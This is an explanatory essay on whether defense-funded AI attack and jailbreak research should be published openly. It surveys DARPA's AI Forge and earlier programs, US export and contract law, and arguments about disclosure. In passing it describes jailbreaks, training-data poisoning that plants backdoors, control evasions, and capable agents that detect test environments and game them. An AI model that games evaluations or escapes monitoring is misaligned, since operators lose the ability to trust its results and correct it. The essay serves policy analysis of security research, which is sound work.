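# Should AI attack and jailbreak research be published openly when defense agencies fund it?

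## What defense agencies fund and what can be published

AI attack research is the study of how people can make an artificial intelligence (AI) model misbehave and how a model might escape the limits its operators set. It is part of computer security, in which researchers break into systems to learn how to protect them. Universities do much of this work. In the United States, military and intelligence agencies fund some of it because they want to use AI in their own operations and need to know how an enemy could break it. An agency that funds research is called its sponsor.

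People who favor open publication, which means releasing a finding to anyone in enough detail to repeat it, argue that defenders fix weaknesses faster when all of them can study the attack. Opponents answer that some findings give criminals and hostile states working tools before anyone can fix the systems at risk, and that a defense agency should not fund that.

### Four kinds of finding

An adversarial attack is an input, or a change to training data, meant to force an AI model into wrong or unwanted behavior. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the US military's riskier long-range research, described a stop sign altered in a way that would not trouble a human driver, which a self-driving car's software mistook for a 45 mph speed limit sign (DARPA, 2019). Tampering with training data, which researchers call poisoning, can plant a backdoor, so that the model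 behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. An engineer who knows about either weakness can retrain the model or add a second check, but a saboteur can use the same knowledge to cause the failure.

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a weapon. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so a single discovery enables many kinds of misuse. Once someone reports a jailbreak, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can train the model to resist it or filter for it. This is much harder with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the developer cannot recall or repair copies already downloaded.

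Control evasions are ways an AI system could escape the monitoring or limits placed on it. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out long series of actions with software tools. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 list of research problems, gives the example that capable agents can learn they are in a test environment and game the test. Operators need to know this, or they will trust meaningless results. Misuse is stranger here than with a jailbreak, because the finding could help either a person who wants an agent to work unobserved or a later model whose training data includes the published description.

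Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model and how that produces its behavior. DARPA wants this research so that operators can predict failures and trace their causes afterwards. The results are explanations rather than attacks, but identifying the mechanism behind a model's refusals also shows what someone could remove to stop them.

### AI Forge

AI Forge, which DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026, is meant to fund university research related to all of these topics. It originated in a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released on July 23, 2025. The sentence called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and robustness, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as partners. R Street Institute's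 *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* counts this among more than 90 federal policy goals in the plan. The plan says technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", a passage that Breaking Defense quoted, and describes this as an obstacle to using advanced AI where lives are at stake. The same part of the plan calls for "AI Hackathons", at which agencies invite outside experts to attack their systems and report what they find.

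DARPA argues for spending public money because the market won't produce the AI that military users need. That AI must withstand deliberate attack and meet strict certification standards, and building it offers no quick commercial payoff. In January 2026 the agency brought together eight frontier AI companies (the developers of the most advanced models) and chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies to agree on the problems. DARPA published the resulting fifteen challenges on June 1 with its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026).

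The challenges fall into three areas with five in each:

- **AI interpretability** covers the causes of model behavior, failures that appear only after many steps, automated explanation, the inner workings of agents, and ways of judging AI systems that do science.
- **AI control**, in DARPA's usage, means techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. The challenges include sealed environments for agents, records of where a model's parts came from, and automatic intervention when an agent strays.
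- **Adversarial robustness** is a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack. Here DARPA wants models that withstand poisoned training data, defenses against AI-driven attackers that probe thousands of times a second, protection for teams of agents and for models that keep learning after deployment, and tests that certifying officials can believe.

None of the fifteen challenges has an attack as its end product, but a team could hardly meet most of them without building attacks. The benchmark challenge calls for measures of performance under an attacker who adapts, so someone has to write that attacker. The evaluation challenge calls for "structured red-teaming to probe for deception and goal drift", where red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weak points. AI Forge will therefore probably produce attack findings as by-products of defensive work,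 which will make it hard to separate the results that are safe to publish from the dangerous ones.

GovSignals, the company that runs the program's web portal, lists the government sponsors in *About AI Forge*. Besides DARPA, NSF and CAISI, they include the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, US Cyber Command, US Special Operations Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's chief AI office and its innovation unit, the intelligence community, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which is roughly DARPA's counterpart for the spy agencies. Some of these bodies have offensive as well as defensive missions. Cyber Command, for instance, attacks foreign networks and protects American ones, so the same finding could interest it for both purposes.

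Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, described its structure in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). A Governing Council, led by DARPA with NSF as co-lead, approves the projects. The frontier companies sit on a scientific advisory board and supply computing power and credits for using their models, while a national security board supplies problems, use cases and realistic data. In return, the companies appear to get intellectual property, access to talent and "early software releases". The early releases suggest that some members will see code before the public does.

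Each project, which DARPA calls a Project Venture, lasts up to a year. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information about universities' abilities, DARPA anticipated budgets from $750,000 to $3 million or higher. The first solicitation capped the total at $1.5 million, including labor and overhead, with computing costs outside the main estimate, according to GovSignals. A university could submit one abstract on one challenge. The council chooses which teams may pitch in person and then selects the winners from among them. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, negotiates the subcontracts, and the winners demonstrate their results to the council after twelve months. GovSignals expects new solicitations about every six months.

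The program's licensing looks very open. In its request, DARPA told universities they "should not respond" if they would not share intellectual property, and it suggested liberal terms such as the MIT License. The solicitation encourages Apache 2.0 but accepts an equivalent if the government approves. The MIT and Apache licenses both let recipients use, change and pass on the code.

A permissive license such as Apache 2.0 governs what people may do with code once they have it, but it doesn't require a team to post its work on the web. DARPA wrote that it intends the results for sharing "among AI Forge forum participants", a smaller audience than the general public. GovSignals describes a published knowledge record in the same secure workspace as submissions and evaluations, but doesn't specify whether the public or only approved members can read it. Still, if a finding circulates under Apache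 2.0 among dozens of universities and several companies, any of them may lawfully repost it unless another rule forbids it. Proposals must also qualify as fundamental research, the US policy term for basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly.

GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges in four areas for the second cycle. The first cycle had fifteen challenges in three areas. The new area, AI Assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. It seems to be partly a regrouping, since the first cycle placed the problem of checking scientific work that exceeds human expertise under interpretability, and mission assurance under control. Other changes are more substantial. Control now includes a challenge on AI systems that do research and development by themselves. Under robustness,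 DARPA has replaced the headings for poisoned training data, continual learning and benchmarks with a call for systems that preserve a mission against adaptive adversaries and recover after a compromise. The emphasis has moved from preventing named types of attack toward surviving attacks in general. NIST's center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

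Probably no team has received money yet. In late August 2026 the portal showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* lists the first cycle as closed, and the company promised the next schedule for October 23. DARPA reports nearly 130 university responses on its program page but mentions no award. Evidence of how defense funding affects publication therefore has to come from older programs.

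### Earlier programs and their papers

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program in February 2019. Most defenses at the time worked only against the specific attack they were designed to stop, and the agency wanted theory and defenses that held against broad categories of attack. Intel, which led one team with Georgia Tech, described its part as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort.

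What makes GARD relevant is how much it gave away. In December 2021 DARPA (2021) announced a public collection from researchers at Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google. The collection had four main parts:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers pit a defense against known attacks
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that predates GARD and that the program expanded
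- APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches, which are patterns that make a system misread the objects in front of it
- a set of deliberately broken defenses from Google, for practice in finding faults

The toolbox covers altered inputs, poisoning, extraction (copying a model by querying it) and inference (learning about its training data). A military agency therefore deliberately helped make working attack code public. Bruce Draper, then GARD's manager, defended the choice by comparing it to cryptography, where open attempts to break systems had improved them. His comparison is a prediction about how the field will develop, which the release itself doesn't test. The attacks in the toolbox also differ from a universal jailbreak in what a misuser gains. To fool an object detector, an attacker needs an opportunity to put something in front of it.

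IARPA's TrojAI program, which began in 2019, studied whether an inspector can tell that a finished model contains a backdoor. NIST ran the contests. It built large batches of clean and poisoned models, scored the teams' detectors on models it held back, and put training sets and a leaderboard on a public website. Releasing the poisoned models posed little risk because they were made for the contest and nobody relied on them for real work.

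Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced on January 29, 2025, is closer to operations (Sherman, 2025, *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems*). It aims to create an AI red team that can attack the military's own battlefield systems and find out what breaks. According to DARPA, researchers had tried the known attacks mostly in simulations or tidy physical settings, and the attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". The public material on SABER mostly describes its purpose and includes nothing on the scale of GARD's toolkit.

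SABER does, however, show that the military reads the open literature as well as funding it. A speaker in Tech Briefs' *Meet SABER* described the program as taking the successes of academic attack research into the operational environment. DARPA's *Future Program* (2025), the notice that announced SABER, lists five references, four of which are papers that anyone can download. If universities had shared that work only with their sponsors, or with no one, DARPA and everyone else would have had less to build on.

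Several well-known attack papers list military sponsors in their acknowledgments. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), on altered images, lists the Air Force Office of Scientific Research along with several companies. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017), on attacking models whose insides the attacker cannot see, lists the Army Research Laboratory. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), on automated jailbreaks, lists DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office. All three papers were published openly, which shows that researchers with defense funding have been able to publish jailbreaks as well as the older image attacks. The acknowledgments are weak evidence of what the sponsors wanted, because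 a grant often supports a professor's laboratory in general and the agency may never have asked for the attack in question.

### The choices between secrecy and full release

The most restrictive option is for the government to classify a finding, so that only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may read it. A team can also deliver an unclassified report to the sponsor alone. Such a report may count as controlled unclassified information, which is US government information that is not classified but that law or policy requires holders to protect. Export control law can also apply, and it requires a license to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. In all these cases the sponsor learns of the weakness, but the company whose model has it may not.

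A research team can instead tell only the affected developers. This works well for a flaw in one company's hosted model, where one security team can change the system, but poorly for other findings. If a jailbreak works on models from many developers, the researchers have to decide whom to tell, and each additional recipient could leak it. The developer of an open-weight model can improve the next version and warn users, but can't change copies people have already downloaded. An interpretability method may have no affected developer.

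One form of delayed release is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers first tell those who can fix a flaw, then tell the public after a fix or a deadline. The period in between is called the embargo. Security researchers have done this with ordinary software for decades. The practice depends on someone being able to fix the flaw in the time allowed. A sponsor may also delay a paper for its own review, whether or not anyone is fixing a flaw in the meantime.

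Under tiered access, the team publishes the main result openly and gives the hazardous details only to vetted applicants, such as other academics or the security staff of AI companies. Someone has to keep vetting applicants for years, and a strict process will exclude unknown graduate students as well as criminals.

Researchers can also publish a paper without code, reporting which models an attack defeated and how often, but leaving out the software and inputs they used. How much protection this gives depends on the finding. A reader may need weeks to rebuild a complicated optimization method from its description, but some jailbreaks consist only of an idea that anyone who understands the paper can use. Leaving out the code also means that a company that wants to test its own model has to rebuild the attack, and it may rebuild it incorrectly and conclude that the model is safe.

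A paper with code removes that problem for both defenders and attackers. It is also the only choice a team cannot reverse, because other people may keep copies of the code. Researchers who begin with a private report can still publish later. GARD's toolbox went further than the usual paper with code by gathering attacks from many sources into one maintained library, which saves work for anyone who wants to run them.

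## What the law and the contract allow

A university team with a new jailbreak may not be free to choose among these forms of release. In the United States, that depends on a presidential policy for federally funded research, the export control regulations, and the university's agreement with its sponsor. The policy strongly favors publication and the regulations mostly follow it, but the university can give up that freedom in the agreement.

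### Directive 189

In the early 1980s, the Soviet military was growing stronger, partly with American technology, and senior Reagan administration officials wanted tighter control over how that technology left the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), they were concerned about scientists' papers and face-to-face meetings as well as machinery. The Department of Defense, NSF, and several scientific societies and foundations paid the National Academy of Sciences for a study of the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University.

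Corson's panel concluded in 1982 that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little of it. The panel didn't recommend complete openness, however. It described a gray area in which the government could justify limits short of classification, and a technology had to meet all four of these tests to fall into it:

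- It is developing quickly, with little time between a discovery and its use.
- It has direct military applications.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally good controls.

For work of this kind, the panel proposed that researchers send the manuscript to the sponsor and the journal at the same time. The sponsor would have 60 days to ask for changes, and the university would keep the final say.

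The tests apply fairly well to AI attacks. A universal jailbreak easily meets the speed test, since people can use it the day they read about it. Whether it has military applications and would soon help an adversary depends on what it unlocks. It would usually fail the test about sources, because researchers in many countries, including China, attack the same models and publish their findings.

President Reagan's policy, National Security Decision Directive 189 (the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, 1985), didn't adopt the gray area. The directive is the source of the definition of fundamental research as basic or applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. It includes applied work, and most attack research is applied. It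 also depends on whether scientists ordinarily publish results of that type, not on how dangerous the results are. Attack research therefore qualifies, because AI researchers ordinarily publish it.

Under the directive, the products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and classification is the means of control where national security requires it. An agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award, and must review its grants periodically afterwards. It may not restrict "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, except as US statutes provide. An agency that thinks a jailbreak is too dangerous to publish is therefore supposed to either classify it, which means clearances and secure rooms, or leave the researchers alone. Researchers may still choose to delay a paper or withhold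 code, but the directive gives a sponsor no power to make them do so.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the time, reported that academics were relieved but argued that the directive and the memorandum sent to the Cabinet with it contained a loophole. The exception for statutes is an obvious candidate, since Congress has authorized export controls by statute. A determined official could also interpret "to the maximum extent possible" loosely.

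The directive still stands, more than forty years later. Officials formally reaffirmed it in 2001 and 2010, according to a 2019 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, quoted in slides hosted by COGR, an association of research universities. The 2010 reaffirmation was probably a Pentagon memorandum issued that May. *Contract Accord 7*, UIDP's guide to research agreements between universities and companies, describes the memorandum as an assurance that the department would not restrict the results of fundamental research, with certain exceptions. The White House (2021) used the directive's definition in a presidential memorandum on research security. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, uses it again in this year's guide to screening research proposals.

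The government now looks more closely at the people doing the research. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes classification and export controls, which restrict information, from the newer research security policies, which deal with researchers' relationships and behavior. Under the Department of War's guide, a professor who has recently co-authored journal articles with someone at a listed Chinese institution may have to agree to measures that reduce the risk before receiving a grant, although co-authorship alone is not grounds for refusal. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) goes further, with automated vetting of proposals and continuous monitoring of some funded projects. None of these measures restricts what a paper may contain, and the strategy also describes American research as a system that "remains open" and calls for less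 over-classification.

Research in particular fields could still become less open. Directive 189 is presidential policy, so a later president can withdraw it without asking Congress. The government already oversees some fundamental research in biology because of its risks, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and Congress could single out other fields for heightened scrutiny. NSF asked JASON which areas of NSF's portfolio were sensitive and how to handle them. JASON responded with *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (2024) and, according to the Congressional Research Service, concluded that the principles of Directive 189 remain valid.

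### Published information and the export rules

Export control is the main statutory exception. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods and those with both civilian and military uses. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and technical data about them. Under both sets of rules, a person can export knowledge by email, in conversation or by handing over code.

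A university's export office would first ask whether the finding is already public. Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), reproduced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Published*, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through libraries, open conferences, unrestricted subscriptions or a public website. Submitting a manuscript to a journal or conference with the aim of publishing it also counts, even if the reviewers are abroad. The provision was in force in August 2026, according to *Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations.

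Publication doesn't free everything from export controls. Some encryption software stays controlled after release, a remnant of the disputes that led to the encryption source-code lawsuits of the 1990s. Certain files for making a firearm also remain subject to the EAR after someone posts them online, if they are ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool. This rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2024), in the provision just before the one in the title. The drafters evidently distinguished information about a weapon from a file that makes one. A working jailbreak resembles the file more than the information, but there is no similar exception for AI attacks, so anyone may post one without a license.

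### What a sponsor's veto costs

Most research goes unpublished for months, and during that time the exclusion for fundamental research matters more. Section 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes technology and software from the EAR if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. The bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that it makes no difference whether a journal accepts the work.

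The definition of fundamental research here resembles Reagan's but adds a condition. *Fundamental Research*, a guide from SLAC, the national laboratory at Stanford, quotes the requirement that researchers "have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons". A university that signs a contract letting the sponsor refuse publication has accepted such a restriction, so its researchers can no longer say that they are free to publish, and the exclusion doesn't apply.

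A university can let a sponsor review a draft without losing the exclusion if the review is to protect patent rights and delays publication only temporarily, or if it is to check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's own proprietary information. The sponsor can also have a right to read and comment on the draft. But the university forfeits the exclusion as soon as it signs a contract that lets the sponsor block publication for other reasons, even if the sponsor never uses that power.

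A sponsor's veto over publication has milder consequences than university training slides sometimes suggest. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included an official answer about a paper whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Presenting the paper did not fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but a researcher who ignored the clearance requirement could face penalties under other laws. The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote these provisions in 2016, superseding that answer, but the current rules have a similar effect. The research exclusion applies again when the restriction ends, and once the paper is public, the exclusion for published information covers it. Losing the research exclusion therefore mainly affects what the team can share before then, and with whom.

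The exclusion also applies only to what comes out of the research, as SLAC points out, not to controlled technology that someone supplies for the work. If an AI company lends a university unpublished software, or an agency lends it data about a weapon, the university has to handle that material under whatever rules already applied to it.

### Foreign students, military systems and hacking tools

Under the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose. Universities encounter the deemed export rule more often than any other part of export law because so many of their doctoral students come from abroad.

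An item subject to the EAR may not need a license. The university has to check whether the item matches an entry on the Commerce Control List, then whether that entry requires a license for the person's country, and then whether a license exception applies. An item that matches no entry can go to most countries without a license, but not to sanctioned countries or certain listed recipients. One exception, in eCFR's *Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*, lets American universities release technology and source code to their own "bona fide and full time regular employees". It can cover a foreign postdoctoral researcher but often doesn't cover a doctoral student.

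The arms regulations are stricter. Their exclusion for fundamental research, which Oklahoma State University quotes from section 120.34, is part of a definition of public-domain information and covers only research at accredited American universities. A project loses the exclusion if the university accepts "other restrictions on the publication" of the results, or if the government funds the work and specific access and dissemination controls apply to the results. The EAR's exclusion covers software as well as information and isn't limited to universities. The arms regulations are unlikely to matter for a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot, but they could well apply to a team that learns how to blind the targeting system of a particular drone.

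Export controls on hacking tools are less relevant than they look. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a few dozen countries coordinate export controls, agreed to restrict products that create, deliver or direct "intrusion software". Security researchers objected that this would stop them from reporting flaws across borders, and the members added an exemption in 2017. The US Commerce Department adopted its version in 2021. That version exempts technology for vulnerability disclosure, defined as reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analyzing it with them. A separate license exception allows many other exports of cybersecurity tools, with limits for some countries and government customers.

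These rules define intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protective countermeasures, and then extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. The countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxes. A text jailbreak that defeats a model's training to refuse doesn't seem to fit this definition. A toolkit that takes over an AI agent, breaks out of its sandbox and runs commands on the host computer might fit. Even then, the exemption would cover a private report to the developer, and the exclusion for published information would cover a public release. Neither seems to cover a private exchange with a foreign colleague who isn't fixing the flaw or publishing it.

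In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export control on the unpublished weights, or trained parameters, of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a scale far beyond any university's budget. The control did not cover weights that anyone can download. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department revises its AI controls often, so a university that wants to send unpublished weights abroad would need to check for later rules. A team that plants a backdoor in a small open-weight model for an experiment can post the resulting model under the ordinary exclusion for published information.

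The American export rules are unusually permissive for researchers who intend to publish openly. Other countries don't necessarily interpret their exemptions as generously. In 2013, a Dutch court ruled that virologists needed an export license to publish research on flu.

### DARPA's terms

DARPA's standard terms for research announcements are based on Directive 189. In the July 2025 version, the agency expects that researchers can meet a program's goals through fundamental research, and for such awards it "does not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind". The wording is clear, but it doesn't promise that DARPA will never restrict publication.

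A proposer says whether it believes its project is fundamental research, but the government has "sole discretion" to decide. If the government selects a project that doesn't qualify, the two sides can revise the work until it does, or the proposer can accept restrictions to get the award. DARPA then writes publication requirements into the agreement. A company can also hold a restricted award while a university subcontractor does fundamental research for it, or the other way round, but the proposer has to explain which parts of the work are fundamental and which are restricted.

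Most of the sponsor's power over publication lies in this discretion. If DARPA can decide at the start that a project is not fundamental, it doesn't need to censor the paper later. A 2008 Pentagon memorandum limits how far DARPA should use this discretion. Basic research counts as fundamental wherever it takes place, and so does applied research on a university campus, except in "rare and exceptional circumstances". Those arise where the work is very likely to disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technology unique and critical to defense, and the parties have recorded the restrictions in the agreement. On that reading, a jailbreak of commercial models should be published openly, but SABER's tests on real battlefield systems should not. A jailbreak that works on both a commercial model and the military product built from it is harder to classify, and such cases will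 become more common as agencies buy more of their AI from the same few companies.

Where a project isn't fundamental, the Pentagon's usual instrument is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's additions to the general federal purchasing rules. In its 2016 wording, a contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract to anyone outside its own organization unless one of three conditions holds:

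- The contracting officer, the official who administers the contract, has approved the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no covered defense information, a category made up largely of controlled unclassified information.

The contractor must ask for approval at least ten business days before the planned release, but the officer has no deadline to answer. The contractor must also put a similar requirement into its subcontracts. A university that never deals with the Pentagon can therefore end up under a veto if a company signs the contract, nobody asks for the written determination, and the company includes the clause in the university's subcontract.

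The phrase "anyone outside its own organization" covers the developer of the vulnerable model as well as the press. A team under this clause therefore needs permission both to make a coordinated disclosure to the developer and to publish a paper.

DARPA also runs more restrictive programs. Its solicitation for Cypher Forge (DARPA, 2026) has separate sections on personnel security and access, submissions that contain controlled unclassified information, and public release of materials. The documents for AI Forge, a different DARPA program with a similar name, are mostly less restrictive.

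### Does AI Forge fit?

DARPA presents AI Forge as fundamental research at nearly every step. It described the planned projects as "university-led, fundamental AI research" in its request for information, and applicants enter "Fundamental Research" as the classification level on a form for foreign participants. These labels and the open licenses suggest that DARPA wants the results to circulate.

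AI Forge's personnel rules are stricter on permanent residents than the law on deemed exports, which treats them like citizens. The lead researcher and any co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. Every other foreign participant needs approval before teams present their proposals. GovSignals tells applicants that this includes permanent residents, each of whom must file a justification, complete a DARPA form and upload two identity documents. Someone on an H-1B work visa may be a technical lead but not a co-lead.

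The AI Forge rule is also stricter than DARPA's general terms. Those require a security review of key researchers' affiliations with, and funding from, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but DARPA says it collects no information on national origin. A French professor with no such ties would need a green card to lead an AI Forge project, but not an ordinary DARPA project.

Part of this may be routine. The DARPA form looks like a visitor check, since applicants enter the presentation day as the purpose and the program manager as the contact. But the limit on who may lead lasts for the whole project, and Directive 189 rules out restrictions on the conduct of unclassified fundamental research as well as on its reporting. Using citizenship to decide who may lead a project seems to restrict its conduct.

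It may also forfeit the export exclusion, though this is less certain. Berkeley Lab tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept "citizenship-based restrictions on who may be included on the research team", or if a sponsor must approve publication. A university in AI Forge could lose the exclusion under that test. The regulation refers more vaguely to restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and a lawyer could argue that this means restrictions on the results and not on the staff. Many universities will assume they have lost the exclusion, because a mistake could lead to a penalty and caution only adds paperwork. They would then treat attack code as subject to the EAR until somebody posts it publicly. Sharing it inside the AI Forge forum wouldn't be enough, because the forum isn't open to everyone.

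The information-protection rules raise a smaller doubt. GovSignals refers to safeguards equivalent to Level 1 of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, with the final requirements to be set at award. Level 1 requires basic precautions, such as controlling who can log in and scanning for malicious software, to protect federal contract information. The purchasing rules define this as information not intended for public release that the government supplies or a contractor produces for it. That includes budgets, correspondence and an agency's test data, but not research results that the team means to publish. Controlled unclassified information would require Level 2 or higher, so the choice of Level 1 is decent evidence that DARPA doesn't expect the first projects to involve any.

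DARPA asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information and classified work. It also asked which government terms usually delay them in signing a subcontract, and gave "publication restrictions" as one example. These may be standard questions, or DARPA may be keeping the option of restricted projects later. The answers GovSignals has posted for applicants cover licenses, budgets and visas at length, but not whether anyone may review or block a paper. That will depend on the subcontracts Riverside Research negotiates. A university that wants to publish a jailbreak should get a written determination that the work is fundamental research, or an equivalent promise, before it signs.

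### One jailbreak, three agreements

Suppose a professor and two doctoral students, one of them an Indian citizen on a student visa, find a universal jailbreak. It works on three companies' hosted models and on one open-weight model. They want to warn the developers, wait 60 days, publish a paper, and give the code only to vetted applicants.

Under its usual terms for a fundamental research grant, DARPA cannot block the paper or choose its publication date. The Indian student can write and run the attack code without an export license. The 60-day wait does not affect the exclusion, because the team still intends to publish. The law makes releasing dangerous code to a few vetted people more complicated than posting it publicly. Under a note to section 734.8, software that researchers decide to keep restricted becomes subject to the EAR, so the university would have to classify the code before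 sending it to a laboratory in Brazil, for example. The code probably matches no entry on the control list and could go without a license.

Now suppose the university signed a contract containing the DFARS clause, with no determination that the research is fundamental. The team needs written approval before it tells even the three companies, and the companies' models stay vulnerable while it waits. The university has lost the research exclusion, so it has to determine the code's export classification before the Indian student works on it. She can probably continue, but a classmate from a sanctioned country might not be able to. If the contracting officer approves the paper, the team can publish and the export problem disappears. If the officer refuses, the agency has kept an unclassified finding from the public, which Directive 189 was supposed to prevent. The agency would answer that the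 project was never fundamental research, and the university would find that hard to dispute because it signed the contract.

In the last version, the sponsor also supplies a military planning assistant's rules for refusing requests, and marks them as controlled unclassified information. The university has to keep them on systems that meet the 110 security requirements the Pentagon takes from NIST. Only people with a lawful government purpose may see them, and the sponsor can add a marking that excludes foreign nationals, which would remove the Indian student from that part of the work. A jailbreak developed against the assistant may also become controlled. The team could perhaps publish the general method if it had worked on public models separately, kept good records, and got the sponsor to agree that the two parts were separate. Otherwise the companies might never learn that the same attack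 works on their products.

The professor can avoid some of this by negotiating before the award, which is much easier than negotiating after someone has found the jailbreak. The university could ask for a review period that gives the sponsor no power to block publication, standing permission to warn affected developers, or two separate projects, an open one on commercial models and a restricted one on the military system. Many research universities refuse to give sponsors a veto over campus research, so a sponsor has some reason to compromise.

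The outcome does not depend on whether publication would do more good than harm in any of the three versions. The grant would let the team post an attack on an open-weight model even though nobody can repair the existing copies. The contract with controlled information could prevent the team from reporting a flaw to a company able to fix it in a week. These texts are therefore good evidence of what researchers are allowed to publish, but very little evidence of whether publishing it is right.

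## Arguments and formal models of when disclosure helps defenders

Computer security specialists have argued for decades, often in slogans, about whether researchers who are free to publish an attack should do so. Swire (2004) contrasts two of these slogans in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*. Programmers and cryptographers say there is "no security through obscurity", meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on nobody knowing how it works. Soldiers and spies say that "loose lips sink ships". Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, thought each group had good reasons in its own field. He tried to work out what differs between the two fields, both of which share features with AI attacks.

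### The case for openness

People can't defend against an attack they have never heard of. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on other companies' models, and hospitals, banks and software firms have built products on all of these models. Nobody has a complete list of these users, but a public paper can reach them. It also reaches students and academics, who may think of a better defense than the developer's.

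Opponents of open publication reply that very few readers can fix the flaws a paper describes. If five companies train the models that nearly everyone uses, researchers can report the flaws to those companies directly. This argument is strong for hosted models but weak for open-weight models, because thousands of organizations may run their own copies, and each has to decide whether to add a filter or switch to another model.

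Publication also lets other people check the work. An attack paper can exaggerate, for example by counting a model's answer as dangerous when the instructions in it would never work. Defenses need checking even more, because developers want people to believe their repairs work, and a repair may stop only one version of an attack. DARPA started GARD because of this weakness. Outsiders can find out whether a repair is this narrow only if they have the attack and can vary it. Under tiered access, a few vetted reviewers could do this checking, which weakens the argument for full release, but whoever picks the reviewers then has a lot of influence over the verdict.

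Another argument for disclosure is that attackers may already know about an attack, so secrecy would keep only defenders ignorant. But some attackers may know more than others. One criminal group may have a jailbreak that thousands of less capable people would like to have. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of his theory, reported from interviews with security experts that knowledge of attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers were "script kiddies", who follow someone else's instructions and are lost when a step fails. A paper with code gives them better instructions. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of ordinary software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets than limited disclosure.

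Finally, secrecy protects companies that sell weak products. A company that expects a jailbreak to stay secret forever can keep postponing the repair. Swire gives a hypothetical example in which revealing security information costs a seller $100 and saves each of its 100 customers $10. Disclosure would save the customers $1,000 in total, but a monopolist may keep quiet anyway because it pays the cost and other people get the benefit. In a competitive market, the customers could demand the information or leave. The example fits the most advanced AI models fairly well because only a few companies make them.

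But researchers can put pressure on such a company without publishing full details. Coordinated disclosure has a deadline for this reason. Researchers can also name the product and report how often the attack succeeds without saying how to do it, which would embarrass the company nearly as much.

### The case for holding back

The main objection to publication is that it creates new attackers, because people who could never have discovered a universal jailbreak can copy one. Supporters of openness answer that criminals usually need more than a jailbreak. Someone who wants to build a weapon, for example, still needs materials and practical skill. This answer is reasonable for weapons but weaker for phishing or malicious software, where producing the text or code is most of the work.

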